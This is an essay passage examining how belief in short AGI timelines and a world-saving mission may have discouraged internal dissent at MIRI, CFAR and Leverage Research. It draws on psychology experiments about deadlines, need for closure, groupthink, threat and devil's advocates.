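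He was grading his own institute's work, but anyone could look up his predictions and object. For 2017 he made predictions only about public research, so outsiders had no forecast to judge the new, secret programme against.

MIRI also said twice in 2017 that it would soon publish something explaining its strategy more fully, as a basis for discussion. In 2018 Soares announced that explaining MIRI's thinking was no longer a priority and ended his post by saying he needed to get back to work. MIRI published many of its background views in 2021 and 2022, after it had abandoned the programme that people might have wanted to question.

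In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. MIRI was spending slightly over $7.4 million that year and had its largest team ever.

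Soares gave up partly because of the deadline, which in his case prompted a review of the plan instead of preventing one. He thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive, and that researchers in this position do better to drop a project and look for one with a real chance of success.

Still, the leadership made the decision. When Soares said that the project had failed, he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Other staff didn't have to follow them, and some kept trying to rescue the research. Soares still had some hope for the theory.

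Researchers may have helped the leaders change their minds. During the pandemic many of them had moved out of Berkeley to live and work together in the countryside. MIRI reported that they then ran more experiments on the most important questions and changed direction more often, and it counted the retreat from the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes. Living together seems to have helped MIRI admit failure sooner, though one might expect it to encourage conformity. MIRI didn't say whether anyone had argued against the programme before Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in it.

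### Despair, then politics

Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out of the situation "through hard work alone". On April Fools' Day 2022 he published a mock announcement that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. He suggested that people stop expecting to survive and try to improve the odds anyway. In June he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave his many reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone.

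In these essays, MIRI's founder told thousands of readers that the plan wasn't working, so it is hard to believe that nobody near MIRI could say so. But *AGI Ruin* also presents people who can do this work as rare. Yudkowsky complained that nobody else had written such a list during the years when he was too busy, and concluded that humanity still had only one person who could.

Christiano replied within weeks with a list of points of agreement and disagreement, which became one of the most upvoted posts in LessWrong's history. So users of the community's main forum rewarded a direct challenge to its founder. But Christiano was already a leading researcher and had never depended on MIRI for his job, so we can infer little from his case about what a junior employee could have said.

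People can conform to pessimism too. A reader of MIRI's 2024 update thought that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. If those concepts were wrong, they would all get stuck in the same place. The reader worried that MIRI had assumed its own concepts were right and then decided that further work was doomed. Selection could cause this mistake, because similar people who fail in similar ways may conclude that the problem is impossible.

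MIRI turned to politics in 2023. Its leaders had less hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. They were also surprised by how sensibly the public and politicians responded to warnings. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new AI training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but thought the other plans it knew of were even less likely to.

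Malo Bourgon, who had just become chief executive, announced the change in January 2024. His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with it in a signed footnote to the announcement. She thought that MIRI's greater strength in the longer run was research and that it should hire more people to do experiments. She wanted technical arguments aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies instead of philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also doubted that regulatory efforts would have much success within three years.

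Thiergart's objection is the clearest case of internal dissent in MIRI's published updates, and few organisations print an employee's objection in the announcement of a new strategy. MIRI went ahead with the change. In May 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) said the organisation's objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and listed technical research on governance among its new priorities. Thiergart had asked for something similar, but the January announcement had already promised research in support of policy, so her objection may have made no difference.

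These updates describe leaders who changed their minds several times when events went against them. None describes a junior researcher persuading the leaders to give up a plan they still believed in, but that may have happened without anyone writing it down, since organisations rarely publish their internal arguments.

MIRI also kept one belief through those changes. Since about 2003 it has held that a very capable AI will be disastrous unless somebody solves a hard problem first. Bourgon wrote that MIRI should drop any old belief that turned out to be wrong, but he also described its staff as sharing "a loose set of intuitions" about the problem's difficulty. Someone who lost those intuitions would have little reason to stay.

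### Warnings the community already had

The community had warned itself about conformity from the start. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that groups drift towards cultishness by default, much as a cool house warms up on a hot day once the air conditioner stops running. He argued that this happens even to groups with a good cause or a devotion to reason, so a group has to keep working against it.

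*Lonely Dissent*, from the same month, is about being the first to disagree. Yudkowsky thought people confuse this with ordinary rebellion, in which rebels have friends and dress alike. He compared ordinary rebellion to wearing black to school, and being the first dissenter to wearing a clown suit there. By 2009 he was worried about the opposite problem, and complained in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* that rationalists were so keen to voice disagreement that they had trouble supporting anything together.

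It's difficult to know whether the warnings worked, because there is no similar community that went without them. Salamon remembers the people who read and discussed these essays as they came out, from 2007 to 2011, as having broad interests and not forming a "school of thought". She thinks the rationalists around CFAR and LessWrong later became one, and if she is right, the warnings didn't prevent it.

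One reason may be that *Lonely Dissent* is mostly about courage. Kwa feared losing the conversations with Soares that his project depended on, and being braver would not have changed that. Taylor felt criticism might be wrong, and an essay that praises people for enduring ridicule doesn't help much with that.

Soares himself had argued in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of blog posts from 2015 and 2016, that guilt is a bad way to make yourself work, even on something enormously important. He told readers to be suspicious of the word "should" and to ask what they wanted to achieve. He also advised them to decide how good a piece of work needed to be, then reach that standard with as little effort as possible. He saw no reason for people to feel as grim as the state of the world.

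He became MIRI's director in 2015, so he had a chance to put this into practice. In his 2018 recruiting post, he wrote that MIRI placed a high value on weekends, holidays and avoiding burnout, and told applicants they didn't need "a halo of destiny". That fits the light workload Taylor remembered, but she still felt guilty about criticising the community. The series may have done more to stop people overworking than to stop them feeling guilty about their doubts.

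MIRI plainly understood that a deadline can spoil people's judgment. In its December 2017 plan for saving the world, it wrote that irreversible decisions about humanity's long-term future would go catastrophically badly if people made them under strong time pressure. It therefore wanted to end the immediate danger first and give everyone time to think. A year later Soares wrote that "haste is essential" for MIRI's own research. This is consistent with the earlier warning because a research programme, unlike an irreversible decision, can be abandoned.

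### CFAR starts again

CFAR reopened its workshops in 2025 after about five quiet years. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, published that September, CFAR asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality" instead of "the Center", so that it wouldn't seem to claim to be the one central place for the subject. Salamon wrote that fear and urgency had helped create "tricky dynamics" in the past. She had also come to worry in 2020 that too much of her work, both at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI, was aimed at getting large numbers of people to line up their beliefs, as a political party does.

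In her December post, she wrote, "I was scared about AI risk, all the time." She also used to claim, in effect, that CFAR was running itself in the best or most rational way. So whenever somebody argued in public that it should do something differently, she thought she had three options: change what CFAR was doing, refute the critic, or arrange for people like that not to say such things next time, for example by withholding information about how CFAR worked.

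This is a leader's own description of how a mission got in the way of questions about strategy. The difficulty began with the claim to be doing what was best. The head of an ordinary school can simply tell a critic that other schools do it differently. Someone who believes she is responsible for whether the world survives, and claims to have the best available plan, can't easily do that, because if the critic is right, she is failing. Salamon was writing about public critics, but staff would have lacked some of the same information.

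CFAR now presents itself as one group with its own working assumptions, which it keeps separate from claims about what is objectively best. It has also made all its instructors very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them, and notes that Yudkowsky had said so before she believed it. The change also means most of them don't depend on CFAR for income or a sense of purpose, so they can ask whether it should change course or close.

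The old CFAR got most of its donations from people worried about AI, who gave largely because it found recruits for MIRI. Salamon has no proven way to fund the new CFAR, which is a risk. But donors who expect recruits also give an organization a reason not to question whether recruiting is right.

CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* says the November workshop was the first of CFAR's main type since 2022. Salamon thought it had avoided the old problem of treating participants as people to work on. She felt relaxed, and another instructor said that for the first time he liked the participants instead of feeling at war with them. In the most popular activity, participants took turns as "hero" and "sidekick" for about ten minutes each, which is much safer than choosing a hero for life. But these are mostly the organisers' impressions of one full workshop and a tiny trial run.

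Duncan Sabien, the former CFAR instructor, replied to the September post that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He said that some of the staff had pursued their own agendas in the past, often without saying so, and had sometimes put them ahead of participants' interests. He thought that for more than 95% of participants this hadn't been a problem, but he wouldn't give much weight to assurances from the same people that they had changed.

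Sabien gave no details of specific incidents, and another reader objected that CFAR couldn't answer the accusation without them. A different commenter had found the old workshops often very helpful but thought they had also quite often damaged people's thinking, because newcomers had too little say in how the group described itself. That commenter thought CFAR had tried several fixes without addressing the cause. The move to part-time work is the most promising of the new changes, because it makes objecting easier even if Salamon behaves much as she did before.

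## What do experiments show about deadlines, threat and dissent?

Psychologists have tested how pressure affects dissent by giving some small groups a deadline or a threat and planting a member who disagrees. No such comparison is possible for MIRI in 2017, because nobody can rerun that year without the short timelines. Most of the experimental groups were students who met for about an hour, so the experiments can show whether and how pressure can silence people, but not how much it silenced researchers who had known one another for years.

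### Dissent near the end of a meeting

Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster published the most direct test of a deadline in 1991, and Kruglanski describes it in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004). Groups of scouts in Tel Aviv had to decide where to hold their two-week working camp. They could go to Naan, an established kibbutz with lawns, tennis courts and a swimming pool, or to Ktorah, a new desert settlement without indoor bathrooms. The scouts were idealistic and overwhelmingly preferred Ktorah.

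In each group, the experimenters secretly asked one member of average popularity to argue either for Ktorah or for Naan. Some spoke near the start of the discussion and some near the deadline. Others spoke just as late, but after the experimenters had postponed the deadline, so their groups had as much time left as the early groups. The experimenters then measured how far the other scouts' opinion of the speaker had changed.

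Timing did not significantly affect the standing of speakers who argued for Ktorah. The standing of those who argued for Naan did not fall significantly if they spoke early, but it fell a lot if they spoke just before the deadline. It fell less when the deadline had moved, but still substantially.

The fairest test of the deadline compares the two sets of late speakers, who interrupted at the same stage and differed only in how much time remained. The scouts were harsher when time was short. But they were also harsher on late speakers whose deadline had moved than on early speakers, perhaps because the group had begun to settle on an answer. Kruglanski's description gives the direction and statistical significance of these changes, but not their size.

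Kruglanski attributes the result to the need for closure, the wish for a definite answer now. People with a strong need for closure seize on whatever comes to mind first and stick to it, and a dissenter keeps them from settling the question. If he is right, other things that make thinking harder should have the same effect. To test this, he and Webster asked students at the University of Maryland to discuss compulsory drug tests for athletes, which most of them favoured. Students who worked in a noisy room gave lower ratings to an accomplice who argued against the tests.

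Noise also makes people irritable, which could explain the result, so the experimenters repeated the study and let some groups decide by majority vote. Groups exposed to noise turned on the dissenter only when they needed her agreement, not when they could outvote her. In a further experiment, noise made students think better of an accomplice who argued for the popular view, which irritation wouldn't explain. These further experiments make the finding more credible, although the same researchers ran them.

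The voting result suggests that objections to secrecy would cause an institute the most trouble. A director can overrule a junior researcher who thinks the plan is weak and carry on, but he can't so easily overrule someone who wants to publish, because a secret stays secret only if everyone keeps it. This fits Taylor's account, in which the strongest pressure concerned talking and writing in public, though her colleagues may simply have thought publication was more dangerous.

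The scouts had to reach an answer by the end of a meeting. Expecting AGI in 5 to 15 years doesn't require anyone to agree that soon. In that respect MIRI's researchers were more like the scouts whose deadline had moved, and the experiment gives little reason to expect a distant date to make people constantly hostile to dissent. Limited time with the boss is a closer match to the scouts' original deadline. Kwa's team talked to Soares in one week out of six, so an objection raised on the last day of that week could have left everything unsettled for the next five weeks.

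### Who gives way

In 1993 Kruglanski, Webster and Klem told participants that they were members of two-person juries. The experimenters gave some of them a legal analysis that supported a fairly firm verdict, and left the others with little more than a hunch. Background noise again made people keener to reach a quick agreement with the other juror. Those with a firm opinion tried to get it by refusing to move, while those with a hunch got it by changing their minds.

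A director who has thought about a plan for years will usually have a firm opinion of it, while a recruit who suspects something is wrong with it will usually have only a hunch. If both feel they need to settle the matter, the recruit is likely to be the one who changes their mind, even if neither of them intends it. This could explain some of the deference that Salamon described at CFAR, where she knew a lot and kept much of her reasoning to herself. Beginners also change their minds when they learn from experts, so the change alone doesn't show whether the recruit was right to make it.

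In *Motivated cognition and group interaction*, by De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999), students in groups of four played managers who had to divide a cash prize among deserving employees. In one experiment the researchers put some groups under time pressure, and supportive remarks made up a smaller share of what people in those groups said.

De Grada and colleagues measured pressure to conform in a separate experiment with ten groups, five made up of people who scored high on a questionnaire about their need for closure and five of people who scored low. The discussions lasted 46 minutes on average. Members of the high-scoring groups reported more pressure, on a questionnaire with items such as having kept dissenting views to themselves so that the group could finish in time. Two observers who watched the videos without knowing which groups were which also saw more pressure in the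 high-scoring ones. A few members also did a larger share of the talking in those groups than in the low-scoring ones.

This experiment had only ten groups, and it compared different kinds of people rather than different deadlines. It supports the idea that deadlines cause conformity only if a deadline makes ordinary people behave like those who always want a quick answer. MIRI may have attracted people who are comfortable with open questions, since anyone who can't bear them is unlikely to enjoy years of work on what "optimization" means.

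Kruglanski, Pierro and Mannetti write that laboratory and field research links the need for closure to a wider pattern that includes support for autocratic leaders, rejection of dissenters and resistance to change. If they are right, a frightened group might want one person in charge even if that person would prefer debate.

Webster also found that the effect disappears when people expect to explain how their group reached its decision. She gave groups of three students orange juice, some of it with vodka, and asked them to choose among three candidates for a student office. Each member had read information that favoured candidate A, but the group's combined information favoured C. Students who drank more alcohol were keener to agree quickly. They mentioned less of what only they knew, and fewer of their groups chose C. None of these differences appeared when students expected to explain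 the decision to the experimenter on tape.

Alcohol may not affect a group the way a deadline does, but the result suggests that a group that wants a quick answer can avoid the damage if its members will have to explain themselves to somebody. MIRI gave up some of that accountability when it became secretive. Its rule against asking colleagues about their projects also kept their information separate, much as Webster did with her students' information.

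### Groupthink

The best-known theory of why groups suppress doubts is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in the early 1970s after studying decisions such as President Kennedy's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He thought that members of a close-knit group could come to want unanimity more than a realistic view of their options. In his view, the danger was greater if the group was cut off from outside experts, had no methodical way of making decisions, and had a leader who pushed a favoured plan. He later added stress from an outside threat to these conditions. The signs he described included self-censorship and an unquestioned belief in the group's morality.

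Much of this sounds like the complaints about MIRI and CFAR, but the evidence for groupthink theory is mixed. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed historical cases and eleven laboratory studies. He found little support for the idea that closeness causes groupthink, which Janis had considered the most important part of his theory. In one experiment, by Carrie Leana, groups of strangers censored themselves more than groups of students who had worked together for 15 weeks. Friends may find it easier to disagree because they know the friendship will survive.

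Esser also reports that Mullen and colleagues analyzed nine experiments and found no overall relationship between a group's closeness and the quality of its decisions. They found some evidence that closeness harmed decisions in larger groups whose members were close because they liked one another rather than because they were committed to the task. This is partly reassuring for a group held together by a mission, but the people around MIRI were often friends and housemates as well.

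The evidence that leadership matters is much stronger. Groups generally considered fewer options or used fewer facts when a directive leader ran the discussion, and one experiment found more self-censorship. In Leana's study, groups tended to accept a solution that a directive leader had announced early, but their members privately agreed with it less. An outsider watching those groups would have overestimated how many people the leader had convinced. A forceful director could produce the same silence at a company without a mission or a deadline.

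Studies of real decisions give little support to the idea that time pressure causes groupthink. Moorhead, Ference and Neck proposed giving time pressure a larger role after studying the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. But McCauley compared eight government decisions and Tetlock and colleagues compared ten, and neither found that the situation a group faced, including any time pressure, predicted groupthink. Samples this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and most of the decisions were made in crises, so the groups' situations differed little. Even so, these studies looked at powerful people deciding serious matters over much longer periods than an hour in a laboratory.

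McCauley also concluded that advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam cases had agreed in public without being convinced, while group members in four other cases had come to believe in the decision. The term "groupthink" therefore covers both self-censorship and sincere conformity, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

Procedures seem to help groups decide well. The jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking met five of the conditions that Janis blamed for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, which researchers credited to the jurors' methodical way of working. Kroon and colleagues found that groups that had to account for their decisions found it harder to agree but took fewer risks and decided better. In a later experiment, the benefits appeared mainly in groups of men. Kameda and Sugimori found that groups decided worse when they had to be unanimous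 than when a majority was enough, which fits the Maryland experiment.

Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counted 24 variables in the groupthink model and found that researchers had still adequately tested only a few. Calling MIRI an example of groupthink therefore explains very little. It is more useful to ask whether the leader announced an answer early, whether anyone outside could check the reasoning, and whether the group had a routine for considering alternatives.

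### What a threat does to a group

Six earlier experiments had tried to make groups decide worse by creating the conditions for groupthink, and had failed. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues succeeded in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). They divided 180 students into 60 groups of three and asked each group to solve a problem at a factory, where work was piling up at the station of an ageing employee named Joe.

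To create a threat, the researchers told half the groups that they were on camera and that classes on campus and in companies would watch the videos of any group that worked badly together. To create a shared identity, they gave half the groups names such as Barracuda and had them list what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. The researchers scored each solution from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers, which the company couldn't do, scored 1. Removing Joe scored 3, and rotating the workers every hour scored 7.

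| Average score for the solution | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| No shared identity | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Shared identity | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A threat improved the work of groups without a shared identity and harmed the work of groups that had one. Setting aside their separate effects, the interaction between threat and identity accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores, a fairly large effect for this kind of experiment. But groups with neither a threat nor a shared identity did just as badly as groups with both, so making a frightened, close-knit institute relaxed and impersonal wouldn't be enough to improve it.

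The researchers' theory also predicted more silencing in the threatened, close-knit groups, but this didn't happen. Members with a shared identity reported less discomfort about raising objections, averaging 1.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.0. Threatened members said that dissenters annoyed them slightly less, though that difference could easily be due to chance. People may not notice or admit that they are discouraging dissent, but judging by the members' own reports, something other than fear of objecting made the solutions worse.

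Turner and colleagues think the groups were protecting their image. In a later experiment, they gave some threatened groups a distraction to blame for a poor result. Those groups found significantly better solutions than threatened groups with no excuse. A group may search more honestly for a good answer if a poor one wouldn't count against it.

MIRI faced danger from AI itself, which would be the same whatever anyone thought of the institute. It also risked looking incompetent after claiming to be humanity's best hope, and only this second danger resembles the camera in the experiment. CFAR's executives may have been responding to that second danger when, according to Taylor, they discouraged her from saying things that would damage the "brand". CFAR later decided to stop claiming that it ran itself in the best possible way. That decision may work a little like the distraction in the experiment,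 because people can now find a fault without disproving what the organisation says about itself.

Research mostly links other kinds of threat to greater conformity. In 1966 the psychologist John Darley reported that people conformed more when they expected electric shocks. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued in 1981 that organisations under threat narrow their options. In 2011 Gelfand and colleagues compared 33 nations and found stricter norms in those that had faced more threats. But an alarming forecast that people hear at a conference and then discuss for years differs from both the shocks and the national threats. An electric shock is minutes away and hurts only the person who gets it, and a nation forms its norms over generations.

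### Conviction, and one ally

So far the experiments mostly concern opinions that people could give up without feeling they had done wrong. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, tested an issue that many people consider moral. They recruited students who opposed torturing suspected terrorists and asked them beforehand how far this opinion reflected their core moral values. In the laboratory, each student believed she was exchanging opinions by computer with four others before a discussion. The computer showed her that all four supported torture, or that three did and one slightly opposed it, and then asked for her own view.

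Of the 163 students whose answers counted, 80% expressed less opposition than before. On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), the average moved from −2.28 to −0.20. The students then answered again in private, believing they had disconnected from the group, and the average was −0.23, so there was no clear sign that they had been pretending. But they had given their public answers only moments earlier and may have wanted to be consistent.

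The shift was probably smaller than it looks. The researchers kept only students who had opposed torture in the first questionnaire, and some of them would have given a milder answer the second time even if nobody had tried to influence them. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the others' opinions.

Students with stronger moral conviction moved less, by about 0.3 points for each step up the five-point conviction scale, even after the researchers controlled for how certain the students were and how important they thought the issue was. Conviction explained only about 2% of the differences between students beyond what certainty and importance explained. The researchers measured conviction instead of changing it, so something else about these students could have been responsible.

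Having an ally made more difference. Students who saw one other person slightly oppose torture moved about 0.9 points less than students who faced four supporters, which is roughly the effect of three extra steps of moral conviction. It might have helped Kwa and his teammate Peter Barnett to know early that they both found talking to Soares uncomfortable. A rule against asking colleagues about their work makes allies harder to find, because people can't learn that someone else has the same trouble.

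An earlier study gives a reason to distrust what people say about their own courage. Aramovich and colleagues report that Hornsey, Smith and Begg told students that most of their university disagreed with them about a social issue. Students with strong moral convictions said they would be more willing to speak out, but the effect disappeared when the researchers gave them a chance to act.

What the conviction is about also matters. In the torture study, participants held a moral view that the majority didn't share. At MIRI, nearly everyone agreed that it would be terrible for AI to kill everyone, and they disagreed about timelines, secrecy and research methods. A researcher who thinks a mathematical approach won't work has no particular moral conviction to help her resist the majority, but her colleagues might have one against her if they believe her doubts are slowing down work that could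 save lives. Aramovich and colleagues note that people tend to keep their distance from those who differ from them morally, so shared conviction could make a group less patient with someone whose doubt looks like a lack of concern.

### Members who object because they care

In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, Packer (2008) argued that people who identify strongly with a group, feeling its successes and failures as their own, usually follow its norms but may challenge a norm they think is harming the group. His normative conflict model distinguishes this dissent, which aims to change the group, from disengagement, in which people stop conforming because they have stopped caring.

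The model predicts that the people who object to a bad plan will be those committed to the group. A researcher who barely cares about her institute can ignore the plan and look for another job. Packer and Chasteen tested this prediction in four studies in *Loyal Deviance* (2010). Strongly identified members who recalled past disagreements said they had spoken up for the good of the group. In experiments, these members were willing to dissent when they thought about how a norm could harm their group. Packer's *Avoiding groupthink* (2009) likewise found that weakly identified members stayed silent about collective problems, while strongly identified members objected.

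The study by Hornsey and colleagues shows that willingness to dissent is easier to measure than dissent itself. Some studies of employees have found that people who identify with their employer are more likely to break its rules for its own good, some have found that they are less likely to, and others have found no relationship.

Lisa Thiergart's signed footnote fits Packer's model, but Kwa's silence fits it less well. Kwa wanted the project to succeed and thought it needed Soares, so his commitment gave him something to lose by objecting.

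Packer's model suggests why the same mission can lead to both dissent and silence. A committed member wants to avoid harming the cause, so she has a reason to object when she thinks about the harm a bad plan could do, and a reason to keep quiet when she thinks about the harm an objection could do. Her colleagues influence which harm she thinks about, as Taylor's did when they kept warning her about publishing. On Packer's account, the more Taylor cared about the mission, the more such warnings would have discouraged her.

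Someone who cares about AI risk but thinks several groups are working on it sensibly can leave a group whose plan she dislikes and still serve the cause. If she accepts a rarity narrative and believes that only one group has a chance, leaving looks like giving up on the world, so she has to argue or submit. That belief could make her a braver critic than an ordinary employee, but it could also make her dread a quarrel that might get her pushed out of the only group she thinks matters.

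This would be fairly easy to test at a real institute. Half the staff could spend ten minutes writing about how the current plan might damage the mission, and the other half about how disagreement might damage it. An outsider could then collect everyone's objections anonymously. If Packer is right, the difference in objections between the two halves should be largest among the most committed people.

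### Can a group appoint its own critic?

A group that has no dissenters might ask someone to play devil's advocate and argue against the favoured plan, regardless of their own opinion. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, had doubted for years that this would work. She describes her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article in Spirituality & Health.

In one of them, four people sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss how much money an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. Almost everything on their screens came from a script. Each participant saw two others agree with her that the sum should be low. The fourth member either agreed too, argued for a high sum because that was her real opinion, or did so because the experimenter had asked her to. The sincere and the assigned critics used the same words.

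Participants who faced the sincere critic produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides more evenly, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons they had been right. On this evidence, an institute that appoints a critic to challenge its views could become more confident in them.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tried to make the devil's advocate technique more effective by bringing the role closer to sincere dissent. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who disagreed. In some groups she was sincere. In others she played devil's advocate, and her real opinion was either unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to match it. Only the sincere critic led participants to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate made no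 significant difference, even when participants knew she believed what she argued.

Nemeth thinks this is because nobody can change the mind of someone who is playing a part. People facing a sincere opponent have to consider that she might be right and that they might have to persuade her, whereas they can simply wait for an assigned critic to finish. The published summaries give no effect sizes, and Nemeth was testing a view she already held, so evidence from other researchers is important.

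Some of it supports her view. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment on groups of three drawn from 201 employees and managers, who are closer to the staff of an institute than students are. Real disagreement among members made groups less likely to look only for information that supported their favourite option, and it did this better than a devil's advocate did. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which members could find the best of four candidates only by pooling what they knew. Groups that began by agreeing on the wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one, and groups that began with disagreement did better.

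But a devil's advocate can be better than nothing. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, another experiment in which groups had to pool their information, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out, according to the study. An assigned critic seems able to bring out facts that people haven't shared, even if she doesn't make them doubt themselves.

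If a group wants to review its strategy while most people keep working, its choice of reviewer therefore matters. The director would probably do better to choose someone who already thinks the plan is wrong than to tell his most loyal researcher to be ruthless. If selection has left nobody like that on the staff, he will have to look outside. Kwa's team found such a person in Shlegeris, but only towards the end of the project.

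## How did the same beliefs work out in differently organised groups?

An institute can bring in an outside critic only if its members still talk to outsiders. Several groups in and around the rationalist community believed that humanity's future might depend on them. Some lived and worked almost entirely among themselves, while others had customers, rivals and friends elsewhere. If the belief alone made people conform, it should have done so in all of them. Comparing the groups can show whether the belief always had the same result, but it can't establish what made people conform, because people chose which group to join.

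### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders, an American philosopher, founded Leverage Research in 2011. Lydia Laurenson, in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), describes his plan as a chart of about ten boxes. The first box read "Answer all philosophical questions" and the last "Improve the world as much as possible". The boxes in between included steps such as understanding society and gathering resources.

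According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post by someone who befriended several members between 2016 and 2018, the group planned to develop theories of human behaviour while building power, and then to take over the government of the United States or the world. Members told one another that no other organisation had a plan that could work. Zoe Curzi remembered a supervisor confiding that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant. Jessica Taylor quotes the passage in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, which Curzi's 2021 essay about Leverage prompted her to write.

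This was a more extreme rarity narrative than the one Taylor describes at MIRI, but AGI had little to do with it. Laurenson reports that most of Leverage's researchers decided early on that nobody could work on AI safely, and left it alone. So if Leverage discouraged questions, a belief in short AGI timelines probably wasn't the reason. Leverage did have a more ordinary deadline, because in 2017 Anders promised the investor Peter Thiel that within three years it would find or train ten "masters", people who excelled at some discipline.

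About half of Leverage's members lived in the group's apartment building in Oakland. Brennan reports that Leverage provided meals and transport and handled researchers' post, so many got their work, friends, partners and housing through the group. Some foreign staff also needed their jobs to keep their visas. Each paid member had a "trainer", who was part manager and part therapist. A member who told her trainer about a doubt was therefore telling someone who judged her work and could treat the doubt as a personal problem.

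### Two kinds of team in one building

Leverage was a collection of small teams, and some did much better than others. Brennan's interviewees said that teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency called Reserve, tended to work well. The teams that got into trouble spent up to ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. Some of their members came to believe that harmful mental processes, which they called demons, could pass from one person to another. All the teams had the same founder and mission, so the mission alone can't explain why some went so wrong.

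Nevin Freeman, who led the cryptocurrency project, sometimes helped the psychology researchers. When they told him they could sense information about a person standing several feet away, he suggested testing whether they could tell if someone was behind a wall. They brought him examples instead, and he could always think of another explanation. Freeman was free to remain unconvinced because he had his own project to return to. He still liked some of the group's techniques and thinks his colleagues were on to something real.

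James Dama, a physicist, moved to California in 2017 to join Leverage's start-up incubator. It soon fell apart, and he transferred to the psychology programme. By the following summer he was having panic attacks and lashing out at people. He had had terrible nightmares long before he joined, so we can't attribute all of this to the change of team. Brennan also reports that Leverage disliked firing people and moved those who fitted badly from one team to another, so the troubled teams may have had more members who were already struggling.

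The healthier teams could do little about the others, because each team kept its research secret from the rest. Anders took secrecy seriously enough to have members practise it. In 2015 he told established members to hide certain information from the trainees they lived with, and told the trainees to try to find it out, which they failed to do.

### A warning about safety

Leverage also provides a clearer case of a leader discouraging an objection than anything former staff have reported about MIRI. Its researchers had taken up bodywork, in which one person touches another and both pay attention to what they feel. On 4 July 2018 Emily Crotteau, one of the most skilled at it, called a meeting about its dangers. She listed bad effects including headaches, fever and fear, and her colleagues added panic attacks and paralysis. She recommended slowing the research down.

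Crotteau told Laurenson that, soon afterwards, Anders suggested Crotteau had done something bad, because her warning had made other people less willing to experiment. Anders remembered the dispute differently. He had believed that Crotteau and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. Laurenson thinks money caused the quarrel, since bodywork impressed funders and Anders had promised them ten masters.

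Crotteau thought about leaving, but stayed because she expected things to get very bad and didn't want to abandon her colleagues. She kept objecting and suggested that Leverage stop hiring, but it didn't. Packer's model predicts this kind of dissent from committed members. Her commitment made her speak up, but it also meant that Anders could ignore her without her leaving.

Anders ended the project himself in June 2019, much as Soares gave up MIRI's research programme a year later. An internal inquiry concluded in 2022 that many of the bad experiences had come from how difficult it was to run an intense and unusual project and to attempt psychological self-improvement. Crotteau and Dama, who had both given evidence, thought the inquiry was a whitewash.

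Laurenson employed fact-checkers, but she is a close friend of Dama, who married Crotteau in 2024. She also believes that some of the strange experiences at Leverage may have been more than imagination. Morris, in *Crying Through the Walls*, calls her history "friendly". Former colleagues also told Laurenson that parts of Curzi's account were wrong. Some people remember Leverage, especially in its early years, as full of independent thinkers, and one called it the most diverse place they had ever encountered. Members repeatedly watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" to avoid becoming one.

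### Benton House

Mike Blume, who used to get out of bed for the sake of humanity's future, was depressed, lonely and out of work when he arrived at this group house. He believed in the mission as sincerely as anyone at Leverage did, but in Brennan's account, his housemates, who shared it, helped him use that belief to learn useful skills and become less depressed. He now works as a programmer and gives money to charities for AI safety and global health.

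Brennan asked people from various groups what an ordinary day had been like. Those from Benton House and similar places talked about learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing games that tested how well they judged their own certainty. People from the troubled groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about such things as whether eating the last crisp had signalled selfishness.

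So people can share a house and believe that the world depends on them without coming to harm. Benton House is weaker evidence about questioning strategy, because Brennan doesn't describe a director there with a plan that residents might have needed to challenge. A practical task helps people check their beliefs against reality, but mostly their beliefs about the task itself. Blume could find out whether he had learned to program by running his programs, but they couldn't show him whether learning to program would help save the world. Similarly, Reserve's founders could see whether anyone bought their currency, but not whether the money would ever improve the world.

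### How far does Brennan's explanation go?

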